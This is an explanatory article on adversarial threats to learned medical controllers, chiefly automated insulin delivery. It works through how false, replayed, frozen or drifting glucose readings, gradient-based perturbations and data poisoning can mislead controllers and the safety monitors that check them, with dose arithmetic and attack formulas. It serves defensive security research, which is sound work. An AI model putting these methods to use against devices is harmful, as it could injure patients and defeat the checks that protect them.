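# Adversarial threats to learned controllers in safety-critical medical systems

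## How learned controllers, safety shields and clinicians share control of a treatment

Some medical devices have a controller, software that uses measurements to choose treatment actions such as a dose or a movement. In a learned controller, engineers fit the decision rule, called the policy, to data or experience instead of writing it by hand. Learned policies are hard to inspect and can fail on inputs unlike those in training, so designers often add a safety shield, a component that can block, limit or replace an action before it reaches the patient. A human supervisor, who may be the patient, a nurse, a doctor or a surgeon, watches over both.

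Adversarial threats are deliberate attempts to make a medical system with a learned controller treat a patient wrongly. Research on them combines medical device security, which covers radio links, passwords and software flaws, with adversarial machine learning, which covers inputs or training data altered to mislead a model. Both fields are relevant because a controller can run as designed, on a computer nobody has broken into, and still order a harmful dose if the data it receives are false.

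Automated insulin delivery is the clearest example of this shared control, and it is already routine care. People with type 1 diabetes produce too little insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, and have to replace it day and night in amounts that change with food, exercise and illness. High glucose does most of its damage over years, to blood vessels, eyes, kidneys and nerves. A severe episode of low glucose can kill within six hours, according to Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) in *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter*.

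### One five-minute cycle

A sensor under the skin measures glucose in the fluid between the cells, and a transmitter sends the value, typically every five minutes, to a controller on a phone or inside the pump. *Securing Automated Insulin Delivery Systems* (Niu and Lam, 2025) describes how the controller computes a dose from the new reading, stored records, an estimate of the insulin still active in the body, and any meal or activity the user has entered. The software checks the dose against set limits, then sends the command to the pump, often by radio. The pump delivers the insulin through a thin tube under the skin. The user's screen shows the glucose reading, and an alarm sounds if it is too low or too high.

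Two delays complicate automated insulin dosing. Glucose in the tissue fluid lags behind glucose in the blood, most noticeably after meals and during exercise, and insulin itself acts slowly. *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery* (Al-Dhaleai, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports that rapid-acting insulin begins to work after 10 to 15 minutes and peaks after one to two hours. By the time a dose peaks, the control loop has run another 12 to 24 times. An insulin-only pump can stop delivery but cannot remove insulin it has already delivered.

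These delays are a major reason most marketed systems are hybrids. The software adjusts the background flow of insulin (the basal rate) and often adds correction doses, while the user tells the system about meals and takes a dose for them.

### The arithmetic of a dose

Three numbers are enough to follow most of what can go wrong. The target is the glucose level at which the controller aims; in a study of children using a marketed pump, Zanfardino, Iafusco and colleagues (2026), in *Real‐World Effectiveness and Safety of a Tubeless Automated Insulin Delivery System*, set it at 110 mg/dL. Insulin sensitivity is the fall in glucose that one unit of insulin eventually produces. It differs between people and over the day, and 50 mg/dL per unit is a convenient round value. Active insulin, or insulin on board, is the part of earlier doses that has yet to act. A simple correction dose is then

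dose = (reading − target) ÷ sensitivity − active insulin.

With a reading of 210 mg/dL and no active insulin, the correction is (210 − 110) ÷ 50 = 2 units. Suppose instead that the patient took 2 units an hour ago and the system counts insulin as active for two hours, as in the study of children. If the effect fades linearly (real systems use curves), 1 unit is still active, so the correction drops to 1 unit.

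The subtraction keeps the controller from repeating doses that have not yet taken effect. Without it, the controller would order 2 units at noon, again at 12:05 and again at 12:10, since the glucose would not yet have moved. That is 6 units, enough to lower glucose by 300 mg/dL in a patient who started at 210. False readings also cause dosing errors, in proportion to how wrong the readings are. A reading 50 mg/dL too high leads to one extra unit, and a patient who should have reached 110 reaches 60. Commercial algorithms are more elaborate than this formula, but the formula gives errors of the right size.

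Doctors judge the result mainly by time in range, the share of time that glucose stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL. Zanfardino and colleagues applied goals of more than 70% of time in range, less than 4% below 70 mg/dL and less than 1% below 54 mg/dL. These measures are averages, so they are poorly suited to studying attacks. The team assessed 15 days of data at a time, and 1% of 15 days is 3.6 hours, so a patient could spend three hours of one night below 54 mg/dL and still meet that goal.

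### Policy, observation, action and reward

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by letting it act, scoring the results and adjusting the policy to raise the scores. Huang and colleagues describe insulin dosing this way. The controller observes only recent glucose readings and the insulin doses from the same period. The patient's true state also includes food in the stomach, exercise in the last few hours and insulin now in the blood, which the controller has to guess from the pattern of readings. Engineers call such a problem partially observable.

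The action is the pump's infusion rate. In this design the network outputs a number *a* between −1 and 1, and a formula turns it into units per minute:

rate = 5 × e^(4(*a* − 1)).

An output of −1 gives almost no insulin, 0 gives about 0.09 units a minute, and 1 gives 5 units a minute. The exponential allows fine control over small doses, but it also allows very large ones. Five minutes at the full rate would deliver 25 units, enough to lower glucose by 1,250 mg/dL at the sensitivity used above. This controller learned in a simulator, where such a mistake harms no patient.

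The reward is the number that scores each outcome. Huang and colleagues build theirs on an established index of glucose risk,

risk(*g*) = 10 × [1.509 × ((ln *g*)^1.084 − 5.381)]²,

where *g* is glucose in mg/dL. The index is close to zero at 112 and reaches about 7.7 at both 70 and 180. Beyond those limits it climbs much faster on the low side. A glucose of 40 scores about 36, and on the high side it takes roughly 310 to score as badly. The reward is the negative of this risk, rescaled to lie between −1 and 0, and an earlier version that the team took as its starting point adds a flat penalty of −15 at or below 40. Their own change makes the reward fall off smoothly between 70 and 40, because the earlier version hardly discouraged mild lows.

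The policy is the rule that links observation to action, and training searches for the policy with the highest average reward. The reward comes from the next glucose reading, so one false reading during training corrupts both the controller's observation and the reward for its last dose. If the policy stays fixed after training, the reward has no further effect.

### Monitor, shield and fallback

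Writers on safety use the terms "safety monitor", "safety shield" and "fallback controller" loosely, but the differences between them determine what a given defence can do. A safety monitor only judges whether a state or proposed action is dangerous. A safety shield can change the action. A fallback controller is a simple, trusted controller that takes over when the learned one is unsafe.

The design by Huang and colleagues combines a monitor, a shield and a backup controller. The monitor uses a prediction model to forecast glucose after each candidate sequence of doses, and marks the sequence as unsafe if the forecast falls below 54 mg/dL. The shield discards the unsafe candidates and picks the one with the highest reward from the rest. If none remain, a safety controller built on clinical experience supplies the dose. Simulated adults spent 72.51% of the time in range, an improvement of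 2.54% on the baseline model, without more severe highs or lows. The evidence comes only from a simulator, and the design was meant to contain the policy's mistakes, not an attacker. The forecast starts from the same sensor readings as the policy, so if those readings are false, the monitor may approve the wrong dose even when working as designed.

Patients already use devices with comparable parts. The A8 TouchCare Nano, the marketed pump in the study of children, can switch from its automatic mode to a simpler one that suspends insulin when it predicts low glucose. It switches after more than three hours without sensor data, after eight hours of maximum delivery during persistent high glucose, or after five hours of minimal delivery. These limits suit faults such as a dead sensor or a blocked tube, but they would be slow to counter a deliberate attack. The pump's other safeguards may act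 sooner.

In a trial of PEPPER, a system that advises patients on mealtime doses, a shield of safety limits constrained a median of 5% of the recommendations. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, a review of randomized trials by Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues (2026), reports this figure and also covers an exercise-aware insulin system whose low-glucose safety layer is itself a neural network. A shield can therefore have the same weaknesses as other learned components. GlucOS, a research insulin system, instead surrounds its dosing model with protections designed on the assumption that the model may be malicious.

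### What the supervisor can see and do

At home the supervisor is usually the patient or a parent, who sees a glucose curve, the doses and the alarms. They can pause the pump, eat sugar or do a fingerstick test, which is their strongest check because it bypasses the sensor. Zanfardino and colleagues told families to do at least two fingersticks a day, and another whenever a reading did not match symptoms or expectations. A sleeping patient does none of this, and Niu and Lam point out that an attacker who tampers with the controller's device could suppress alerts or trigger so many that users turn them off.

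In an intensive care unit, staff have bedside monitors, laboratory results and the drug chart, and they can draw blood or stop an infusion by hand. But a sedated patient cannot tell them about feeling shaky, and they divide their attention among many alarms. When *Technology in the management of diabetes in hospitalised adults* appeared in 2024, marketed automated insulin systems were approved only for outpatient use, and few randomized trials had tested automated delivery in hospital.

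A surgeon operating through a robot has seconds to react, whereas a diabetic patient has an hour. The surgeon watches continuously, which nobody does with an insulin pump, and can stop the instruments or change to a conventional operation. The surgeon's view is the weak point, because the surgeon and the software may depend on the same camera, and a false image can then mislead both.

Trials have measured how often people accept dosing advice, which gives some idea of how closely they check it. Doctors on specialist wards in China adopted 98.9% of the doses that a machine-learning system proposed for patients with type 2 diabetes. At home, patients using ABC4D, a calculator that adapts its mealtime doses to past cases, accepted 78.7% of its recommendations, compared with 93.5% for an ordinary calculator. Rodrigues and colleagues reasonably read the hospital figure as a sign of trust and good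 workflow, but it is less reassuring for security. These rates are all for uncorrupted advice, so they don't show how many corrupted recommendations the same people would have caught.

### What patients use in late 2026

Most marketed insulin systems use one of two older methods instead of a learned controller. Proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control sets the dose from the current glucose error, the accumulated past error and how fast the error is changing. Model predictive control (MPC) uses a mathematical model of the patient to forecast glucose under different doses and picks the best dose. In a randomized crossover trial cited by Al-Dhaleai and colleagues, personalized MPC kept patients' glucose in range 74.4% of the time, compared with 63.7% for PID. Mitra, Hallajiyan and colleagues (2025) state in *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices*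 that the automated systems then on the market did not use machine learning, though they expected the MPC products to adopt it.

That is still broadly true, though some systems, such as the TouchCare pump, are harder to classify. Zanfardino and colleagues call its algorithm "artificial intelligence–based" and report that it learns from the user's glucose patterns, but their technical description is of a combined MPC and PID controller, so "adaptive" may be the better word. The twiist system, which the US Food and Drug Administration cleared for adults with insulin-treated type 2 diabetes in October 2026, works from programmed basal rates and sensitivity factors (Bellini, 2026, *Diabetes Dialogue*).

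Machine learning has entered treatment first through products that advise on doses. Mitra and colleagues list d-Nav, an authorized program that predicts insulin doses, as using reinforcement learning. They give DreaMed Advisor Pro the same label but mark it as their best guess, which suggests that manufacturers disclose little.

A neural network has also controlled an insulin pump directly in trials. The University of Virginia's *Adding AI to Artificial Pancreas Enhances Efficiency, Study Finds* describes a test of the university's Neural-Net Artificial Pancreas in 15 adults as the first clinical trial of a data-driven system. The developers ran their existing MPC algorithm for about 4.5 million simulated days and trained the network to copy its doses, rather than having it learn by trial and reward. Each participant spent one 20-hour session in a hotel on the network and another on the original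 algorithm. Time in range was 86.08% with the network and 87.25% with the original, and Rodrigues and colleagues report no adverse events. Given identical inputs, the two controllers' doses differed by an average of 0.031 units an hour, equivalent to a glucose difference of about 1.5 mg/dL at an insulin sensitivity of 50 mg/dL per unit. The network calculated each dose in 1.4 milliseconds, compared with 8.3 for the original, which makes it easier to run on a pump's small processor.

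This is good evidence that the copy is faithful on ordinary inputs. However, an average over those inputs cannot rule out a large disagreement on an unusual one, and attackers look for unusual inputs.

A successor called AIDANET fits its network into 11 kilobytes. Six adults used it at home for a week, and without meal announcements their glucose was in range 67.7% of the time. A larger trial is under way at UVA Health, the *Fully Closed Loop Study for Adults ages 18 and up*, in which volunteers wear the equipment for four months. Isaacs (2026) reports in *Diabetes Dialogue* that neural-network systems had reached phase 3 trials by October 2026.

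Much of the industry's effort now goes into removing meal announcements. A new consensus framework, which Isaacs summarizes, reserves the term "fully closed-loop" for systems that work without mandatory announcements of meals or activity. The pump maker Insulet has tried such a system in 24 people with type 2 diabetes and plans to apply for US clearance in 2027, MedTech Dive reports. Full automation does not require a learned controller, since CamAPS HX, the system in *Lived experience of fully closed-loop insulin delivery in adolescents*, runs without announcements on a model predictive control algorithm. But full automation does remove a source of information independent of the sensor. In a trial of 24 adults on MiniMed's Vivera algorithm, time in range was 82.3% with full meal announcements and 73.8% with none. The second figure is good, but without announcements the controller could infer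 meals only from the glucose trace, and a false rise in the trace could look like a meal.

### What an attacker can change

An attacker can target the observations, rewards or messages in this loop. Observations include glucose readings and camera images. False data injection replaces true measurements with chosen false ones while the system runs, whereas an adversarial perturbation is a small change computed to push a model towards a large or chosen error. Rewards can be attacked when a controller learns from stored records or when someone uses those records to evaluate it. Altering these data is called data poisoning, and it can plant a backdoor, a behaviour that stays hidden until a chosen trigger appears. Messages include dose commands, alarms, confirmations and the values on the supervisor's screen. If an attacker changes a dose command, the pump can deliver the wrong dose even though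 the controller chose the correct one.

Calling a system "secure" means little without a threat model, a description of what the attacker wants, knows and can change.

- **Goal.** The attacker may want to cause a low in one patient, put a whole product out of action, or produce so many false alarms that people stop listening.
- **Knowledge.** A white-box attacker knows the model's internal parameters. A black-box attacker does not, and has to work from outputs or from general knowledge of how such systems behave.
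- **Access.** This may be a radio link, a phone, a hospital network or a training database. All the points of possible influence together form the attack surface, and methods such as STRIDE and STPA-Sec help analysts list them.
- **Timing.** An attack can come during training, during evaluation or while the device treats a patient. In the last case the hour matters too, since a sleeping patient checks nothing.

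Mitra and colleagues use a threat model that many later cases resemble. The attacker tries to cause a wrong prediction by injecting false data through a connected meter, camera, phone or network while the device is running. The attacker need not compromise the learned device itself, so securing that device alone is not enough.

Unintended faults can have the same effects as attacks. Niu and Lam distinguish malicious attacks from unintended failures such as sensor noise, lost signals, poor calibration and blocked tubing. In one of their examples, a sleeping patient rolls onto the glucose sensor. The pressure weakens the signal, the reading drops, and the controller withholds insulin that the patient needs. An attacker who lowered the reading by the same amount would cause the same response, and the glucose record might look identical.

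The safe action for the shield is the same whether a sensor error is accidental, such as one caused by pressure on the sensor, or deliberate. The difference matters a great deal for testing, because an attacker can try to introduce errors at the worst hour, keep them just inside the monitor's limits and silence the alarm as well. A device that has passed every test with random sensor errors has therefore not yet shown that it can withstand deliberate ones.

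## False glucose readings in automated insulin delivery

Suppose a patient's true glucose is 120 mg/dL, which is on target, and no insulin from earlier doses is still active. An attacker raises the reading by 60, so the controller receives 180. At a sensitivity of 50 mg/dL per unit, the correction formula gives (180 − 120) ÷ 50 = 1.2 units, when the right dose was zero. Over the next few hours, that insulin lowers the patient's glucose to about 60, which is below the usual lower limit of 70 but above 54, the threshold for a more serious low.

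Five minutes after the dose, the reading is still close to 180 because the insulin has barely begun to act. The controller subtracts the 1.2 units still active and gives no more insulin. The reading then falls with the true value. When the patient's glucose is 90, the reading is 150 and half the dose is still active, so the calculated dose, (150 − 120) ÷ 50 − 0.6, is again zero. Glucose stops falling at 60, when the reading is 120. A constant error of *b* therefore moves the patient's glucose to the target minus *b* and keeps it there for as long as the error lasts.

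Subtracting active insulin prevents a second wrong dose but not the first. A cap on total active insulin adds little in this case. With a cap of 1 unit, the controller would give 1 unit of the 1.2-unit dose at once and the other 0.2 as the first unit wore off, since the reading would stay above target until then. A limit on single doses would not help either, because 1.2 units is an ordinary correction. Niu and Lam warn that an attack can stay inside a pump's preset limits and still harm a particular patient at a particular time.

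The same error would delay low-glucose alarms. An alarm set for 70 would not sound until true glucose reached 10. Some pumps, including Medtronic's 780G, suspend insulin when glucose drops below a threshold, and they would suspend it just as late. The formula leaves out two things that protect real patients. The liver releases sugar as glucose falls, and a person who is awake may feel shaky and eat something.

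A falsely low reading takes effect more slowly. If the controller receives 60 when the patient is at 120, the formula gives −1.2 units, which no pump can deliver. The controller can only withhold the background flow, and at 1 unit an hour, withholding 1.2 units takes 72 minutes. The false low also sets off an alarm, which makes the error easier to notice but may lead the patient to eat sugar they don't need.

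### How the type of false reading changes the dose

In the example, the false reading still fell as the patient's glucose fell, which limited the harm. With other kinds of false data, the reading no longer follows the patient's glucose.

If the reading freezes at 180 mg/dL when the patient's glucose is 120, the controller keeps adding insulin, because each dose wears off without the reading falling. A system that counts insulin as active for two hours, fading linearly, orders about 3.3 units in the first two hours and roughly 1.2 more in each hour after that. The first 3.3 units alone are enough to lower glucose by more than 160 mg/dL. The initial error was 60 mg/dL in both cases, but a cap on active insulin is more useful here because it limits how fast the doses can accumulate, though it does not stop them.

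A replay attack sends the controller genuine glucose readings recorded earlier. An attacker could record the rise and fall in glucose after dinner and play it back at three in the morning. If the recorded curve peaks at 220, the controller orders at least 2 units of insulin even though the patient has not just eaten. Niu and Lam note that an attacker can do this without accessing the device or decrypting its messages, as long as the receiver does not check that the data are fresh. An attacker who wants to forge new values must first get past whatever protects the messages. A replayed curve also has realistic noise and shape because it came from a real sensor.

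In a dropout, readings stop arriving. Most systems then eventually return to a programmed background rate, which is a reasonable dose for someone whose glucose is steady. The patient loses automatic corrections and, more importantly, automatic suspension. If they took a large dose just before the signal disappeared, the system can no longer cut their insulin when their glucose falls.

Drift, unlike dropout, is hard to detect because each added error is smaller than ordinary sensor noise. An error that grows by 1 mg/dL with every five-minute reading reaches 60 mg/dL after five hours, and by then the controller has ordered the same 1.2 extra units of insulin as in the first example.

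| False reading | Extra insulin in this example | What the patient could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Constant error of +60 | 1.2 units, then no more | One sudden jump, then a plausible curve |
| Frozen at 180 | About 3.3 units in two hours, then about 1.2 an hour | A flat line |
| Replay of an after-meal curve peaking at 220 | At least 2 units | A rise without a meal |
| Dropout | None, but no automatic suspension | A gap, usually with an alert |
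| Drift of +1 per reading | 1.2 units over five hours | Almost nothing without a fingerstick |

These figures come from the simple formula, and a commercial algorithm would give different ones. The ranking is probably more reliable than the numbers. False readings unrelated to the patient's actual glucose cause the largest overdoses, while gradual distortions of the real readings are the hardest to notice.

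Researchers have simulated several of these errors. *KnowSafe* (2023), a study of how to prevent hazards in insulin systems, describes 441 simulations per virtual patient, with faults in either the glucose reading or the insulin rate. The glucose faults were frozen readings, readings 32 or 64 mg/dL too high or too low, and fixed values of 175 or 80 mg/dL. Both fixed values lie within the normal range of 70 to 180 mg/dL, so an alarm set at the limits of that range would never sound. Walenda and colleagues (2023), as summarized by Niu and Lam, compared replay with denial of service, in which the attacker overloads the system until insulin delivery stops. Denial of service kept glucose out of range for longer and produced larger swings than replay. However, they replayed dose commands, not glucose readings, so their result does not show which false reading is worst.

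Attacks also vary in how much knowledge they require. According to Niu and Lam, an attacker needs hardly any information about the patient or the algorithm to introduce a constant error. A targeted attack requires more, because the attacker chooses values that will avoid alarms and cause a particular wrong dose. Manufacturers often describe the control algorithm in their documentation, so information about it may not be hard to get.

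### A real sensor with a virtual patient

Attackers also need a way to get false values into a real device. In 2017 Reverberi and Oswald found that the radio protocol of the Dexcom G4, a commercial glucose sensor, used no cryptography, which left it open to jamming and forged readings. Newer products encrypt their messages, and researchers have since attacked a learned glucose-monitoring app through a Bluetooth meter. Neither study measured how an insulin controller responds to false data from a physical sensor.

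Bird, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Diabetes Technologies*, studied false glucose readings on a laboratory bench because testing them on people would be unethical. Once a minute, a computer model of a person with type 1 diabetes calculates a glucose level, and two pumps mix glucose solution with a salt buffer to match it. The mixture flows past a commercial glucose sensor in a 3D-printed chamber, and the reading goes through a smartphone to OpenAPS, an open-source insulin controller. OpenAPS calculates a dose, and the model responds to it. The sensor and its data link are real, but the patient, insulin and insulin pump are simulated.

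The team first checked that the parts worked. Their patient model differed from the established simulator it was based on by about 0.4 mg/dL in adults, far too little to affect a dose. The sensor responded about 2.4 minutes after a change in the programmed concentration. In a purely simulated test with a 75-gram carbohydrate meal, OpenAPS kept the virtual patient's glucose in range 87.2% of the time and never let it fall too low. This was close to the 88.8% achieved by the simulator's own dosing method.

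For the attack, the team used one virtual adult and one 60-gram meal. During a set period they replaced the sensor's true readings with higher ones. They then compared the sensor with the virtual patient's glucose using the mean absolute relative difference, which is the average of

|reading − true glucose| ÷ true glucose.

Over three repetitions, this error averaged 3.6% in normal operation and 18.8% under attack. OpenAPS worked as designed throughout, but it suggested more insulin, with a spike about 100 minutes into the run.

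Sensors of this kind have built-in protection that normally shuts them down when readings look abnormal or change too quickly. This one kept transmitting, even though the attack lapsed from time to time, making the readings jump between false and true values. Bird and colleagues reported the weakness to the manufacturer.

The average error of 18.8% is below the 20% that the team cites as a clinical performance limit for this measure, so the attacked sensor would still have passed on average error alone. This is worrying, and the team does not discuss it. Averaging over a whole run dilutes a short attack. For example, raising the reading by 60 when true glucose is 120 is an error of 50%, but if the attack lasted a third of the run and the sensor worked normally the rest of the time, the average would be about 19%. The measure also does not distinguish falsely high readings, which lead to too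 much insulin, from falsely low ones, which lead to too little.

The experiment is strong evidence that false values can pass through a marketed sensor without triggering its fault checks and raise the dose that a working controller suggests. It is much weaker evidence that this would injure a patient. Bird and colleagues write that the extra insulin could become life-threatening if nobody noticed, which is plausible, but they report neither the lowest glucose nor the time below range during the attack. They show the extra insulin only as a curve and don't give a total. All three repetitions used the same virtual adult and the same meal, so they show that the sensor and the fluid system behave consistently, but not how the attack would affect a child, someone asleep, or someone who had just exercised. The experiment also didn't include a real pump with its own limits or a person who could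 look at the screen and doubt the reading.

OpenAPS also calculates doses from predefined equations, so the result is not direct evidence about learned controllers. It does show that a controller without a neural network can be misled.

### What faulty sensors have done to patients

Evidence from patients comes from manufacturing faults. Bird and colleagues point to a recall of Abbott's FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors, some of which gave falsely low glucose readings. Abbott wrote to affected customers on November 24, 2025. In a statement on the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) website, the company traced the fault to one production line, which had supplied about 3 million sensors in the United States. It had received worldwide reports of 736 severe adverse events and seven deaths "potentially associated" with the problem. Fifty-seven of the events and none of the deaths were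 in the United States.

According to the FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall*, serious injuries had risen to 860 by January 7, 2026, while deaths remained at seven. The agency placed the recall in its most serious class. A report of an injury "potentially associated" with the sensor does not prove that the sensor caused it, because people with diabetes have dangerous highs for many reasons. However, some injuries probably went unreported.

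The error ran in the opposite direction to the one on Bird's test rig. Low readings lead to too little insulin, and the harm builds up while the sensor stays in use. Without enough insulin, the body burns fat and produces acids, which can build up and cause diabetic ketoacidosis, a condition that can be fatal. Bird and colleagues also cite a 2023 case report of ketoacidosis in a patient with a defective FreeStyle Libre sensor.

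Much of the harm probably went through people's own decisions. The FDA lists the likely mistakes as eating too much carbohydrate and skipping or delaying insulin, which are sensible responses to a low reading from a trusted device. Neither count separates patients on automated pumps from those who dosed themselves, so the recall is better evidence about human supervisors than about controllers, and it isn't reassuring. The agency advises a fingerstick test when a reading does not match symptoms or expectations, but it also says these sensors are intended to replace blood tests for most treatment decisions. People who relied on the sensor were using it as intended, but they went without the independent blood test that would have exposed the fault.

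An earlier recall involved falsely high readings, the more immediately dangerous error. In 2024 Abbott recalled certain lots of Libre 3 sensors because a small number could read too high, and the FDA warned that this could lead to severe low glucose. Epocrates' *FreeStyle Libre 3 sensors recalled due to risk of incorrect high glucose* (2024) reports two injuries and no deaths by early September of that year. The two recalls do not show that high readings are safer, because the number of faulty sensors differed, and the size and duration of the errors may have differed too.

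Both recalls show that wrong readings can go unnoticed in ordinary use for long enough to injure people. They don't measure the risk from an attack, which would differ from a production fault in several ways. A production fault affects whoever buys the sensor, at any hour, and nobody is trying to hide it. An attacker could choose the patient and the hour, but would have to reach each device.

### A learned controller with false readings

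*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control* (Fox, Lee and colleagues, 2020) introduced RL4BG, a research controller that learned to dose insulin by reinforcement learning in a simulator. It is designed to work without meal announcements, so its neural network has to infer meals from the data it receives. In tests with true readings on 30 simulated patients, the median glucose risk score was 4.24, compared with 8.34 for baseline algorithms, and total time with low glucose fell from 4,610 days to 6. Risk dropped by a further 24% as meal times became more predictable, which suggests that the network had learned the patients' habits.

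Chang, Krish and Rahmati (2024), in *Security Analysis of RL-Based Artificial Pancreas Systems*, tested the same controller with false readings. They simulated two classes of sensor malfunction, either of which could come from a natural fault or an attacker. The first, which they call denial of service, is a worst-case sensor failure. The second, subtle manipulation, is a smaller error that lasts longer and is harder to notice.

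Niu and Lam report in their review that a false reading of 400 mg/dL, the maximum, led to failures from low glucose at rates above 40% within a few hours. They also report that changing readings by about 1 mg/dL in either direction could cause disproportionate harm over time, although they do not quantify that harm. The second result is less dramatic but more interesting, because only it suggests a weakness peculiar to learned controllers.

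A false reading of 400 mg/dL would mislead almost any controller. With a target of 120, the correction formula gives 5.6 units, enough to lower glucose by 280 mg/dL, and it keeps adding insulin for as long as the reading stays at 400. A conventional controller without limits would overdose the patient too. A cap on active insulin would make a large difference here, though it made little difference to an error of 60. The attack is also easy to notice, since a jump to 400 should set off a high-glucose alarm and prompt most people who are awake to check with a fingerstick meter.

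In the simple formula, a change of 1 mg/dL in the glucose reading alters the dose by 0.02 units and leaves the patient at 119 or 121 mg/dL. This change is smaller than ordinary sensor error. Bird and colleagues measured an error of 3.6% in normal operation, which is about 4 mg/dL at a glucose of 120. No patient could notice such a change on a screen, and a monitor that looked for unusual values would have little basis for flagging it. If a change this small can cause serious harm, the controller must be amplifying its effect.

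A neural network can do that because it takes in many past readings at once. Four hours of data at five-minute intervals is 48 readings. For a small change δᵢ to each reading, the change in the network's output is roughly

Δ*a* ≈ *s*₁δ₁ + *s*₂δ₂ + … + *s*₄₈δ₄₈,

where *sᵢ* is the output's sensitivity to reading *i*. Random noise has mixed signs, so most of these terms cancel. An attacker who knows the sensitivities can choose every sign so that all the terms add up. With changes of at most 1 mg/dL, the largest possible shift is then the sum of the sizes of all 48 sensitivities.

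Converting the controller's output to a dose can amplify the error again. In the exponential formula that Huang and colleagues use for their simulated controller, raising the output by 0.25 multiplies the infusion rate by about 2.7. A network whose output changes little when its inputs change slightly would leave little error to amplify, so the danger depends on how the designers trained the network, not just on the fact that they used one.

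Niu and Lam list read access to the model's weights, or an estimate of them, among the requirements for this kind of attack, so it is white-box or close to it. The false maximum needs no such access. In work by Kashyap and colleagues that the same review covers, an attack on a neural network that predicts glucose took as little as 60 milliseconds to compute, far less than the five minutes that typically separate sensor readings. Even random changes to the inputs shifted the predictions by 10 to 20 mg/dL. At a sensitivity of 50 mg/dL per unit, that changes the dose by 0.2 to 0.4 units if the controller acts directly on the prediction. A single error of that size is unpleasant but well short of an emergency.

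In 2024 the team wrote that this class of controller "may be vulnerable" to anomalous inputs. In *On the Security of RL–Based Artificial Pancreas Systems*, an updated summary of the earlier paper, Chang, Krish and Rahmati (2026) state that the class is vulnerable and call for training methods that prepare controllers for hostile inputs. The firmer wording seems fair for RL4BG, but a test of one controller cannot support it for learned controllers in general.

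### Are learned controllers more fragile?

There is a reasonable case that they are. Designers can work out from a dosing formula its largest possible response to a wrong reading, as in the examples above, whereas a neural network's worst response may come from a combination of inputs that nobody has tried. RL4BG also learned in a simulator, where a reading stuck at 400 while insulin builds up was presumably rare or absent, so its behaviour in that situation is partly a by-product of training on other situations.

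No study seems to have fairly compared how learned and conventional controllers respond to false readings. Bird and colleagues attacked a conventional controller and Chang and colleagues a learned one, but the patients, errors and measures of harm differed. Fox and colleagues compared the two kinds directly, but only with true readings. A failure rate above 40% may be very bad, but it is hard to interpret without the rate for a conventional controller given the same false reading of 400.

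Even a direct comparison between learned and conventional controllers could mislead. RL4BG works without meal announcements, so if a conventional controller that receives them did better, the announcements might be the reason. Safety limits could distort the result in the same way if only one controller had them. Small errors computed from a network's weights will also do more damage to that network than to a formula they weren't designed for, so each controller should be tested against the worst errors researchers can find for it.

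The University of Virginia already has a neural network controller and the conventional algorithm it was trained to copy, so researchers could compare how the two respond to false glucose readings. They could give both the same frozen, replayed and drifting readings in a simulator, with the same limits on active insulin, and then search for the small changes in readings that cause the largest dosing errors in each. Because the two controllers were built to give the same doses, a large difference between them under attack would most likely be due to the network.

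## Altered inputs to learned radiotherapy planners and surgical robots

A glucose controller takes a few dozen numbers as input at a time. A learned radiotherapy planner may take 300, and even a small colour image from a surgical robot's camera contains about 150,000. Each additional input gives an attacker another value to alter slightly, and ordinary machine-learning software can calculate which way to change all of them at once.

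### How an attacker computes a small, harmful change

Engineers train a neural network by reducing its loss, a number that measures how far the output is from the right answer. They calculate how the loss changes with each of the network's parameters and adjust the parameters accordingly. An attacker can run nearly the same calculation on the inputs. The result is the gradient, ∇ₓ*J*, a list of how fast the loss *J* rises as each value in the input *x* rises. The fast gradient sign method, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues proposed in 2014, moves every input by the same small amount ε in whichever direction increases the loss:

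*x*′ = *x* + ε × sign(∇ₓ*J*).

The sign function turns positive entries into 1 and negative entries into −1, and leaves zero as 0.

A much simplified planner might take two inputs, the shares of the rectum (*x*₁) and bladder (*x*₂) that receive a high dose. It computes a score, 6*x*₁ − 4*x*₂, then protects the rectum next if the score is positive and the bladder if it is negative. With shares of 0.30 and 0.43, the score is 1.80 − 1.72 = 0.08, so the planner protects the rectum. An attacker who wants the other choice uses a loss that rises as the score falls. Its gradient is negative for *x*₁ and positive for *x*₂, so the attacker lowers *x*₁ and raises *x*₂, each by ε = 0.01. With the false inputs of 0.29 and 0.44, the score becomes 1.74 − 1.76 = −0.02, and the planner protects the bladder instead.

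Moving the two inputs by 0.01 in any other combination of directions would leave the choice unchanged. Random directions therefore have a one in four chance of changing it, and that chance falls sharply as the number of inputs grows. With 300 inputs that each have a sensitivity of 5, changing every input by 0.01 with the right signs shifts the score by 15, while random signs typically shift it by less than 1.

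In a real network the slopes change as the inputs move, so one long step can overshoot. Suppose the loss peaks at *x*₁ = 0.51 and falls away equally on both sides. A single step of 0.02 from 0.50 lands at 0.52, where the loss is no higher than at the start, but two steps of 0.005 reach the peak. The iterated form takes many short steps of size α and recalculates the gradient after each one:

*x*ᵏ⁺¹ = Π[*x*ᵏ + α × sign(∇ₓ*J*(*x*ᵏ))].

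Here *k* is the step number, and Π returns any value that has moved more than ε from the original to within that limit. Researchers call this projected gradient descent, although the attacker is trying to increase the loss. Both methods are white-box attacks.

### A prostate radiotherapy planner

Intensity-modulated radiotherapy uses beams whose strength varies across their width, so that the dose follows the shape of the tumour. Planning software calculates the beams after a person sets how much each organ matters and what dose is too high. The person then reviews the plan and changes the settings, often many times.

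In *Actor Critic with Experience Replay-based automatic treatment planning for prostate cancer*, Abrar, Sapkota and colleagues (2025) trained a reinforcement learning agent to make these changes. Its input is 300 numbers, made up of 100 points from each of three dose-volume histograms, for the prostate, bladder and rectum. These curves show what share of an organ receives at least a given dose. The agent has 18 actions, each of which raises or lowers one of nine settings. For example, it can multiply the weight on an organ by 1.65 or 0.6, or cut an organ's dose threshold by 40%. The reward is the resulting change in a plan score that runs from 0 to 9.

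The team trained the agent on plans for one patient and tested it on more than 300 starting plans for other patients, where it raised the average score from 6.20 to 8.93. Training and testing used real patients' planning data and the team's own planning software, and nobody received radiation from these plans.

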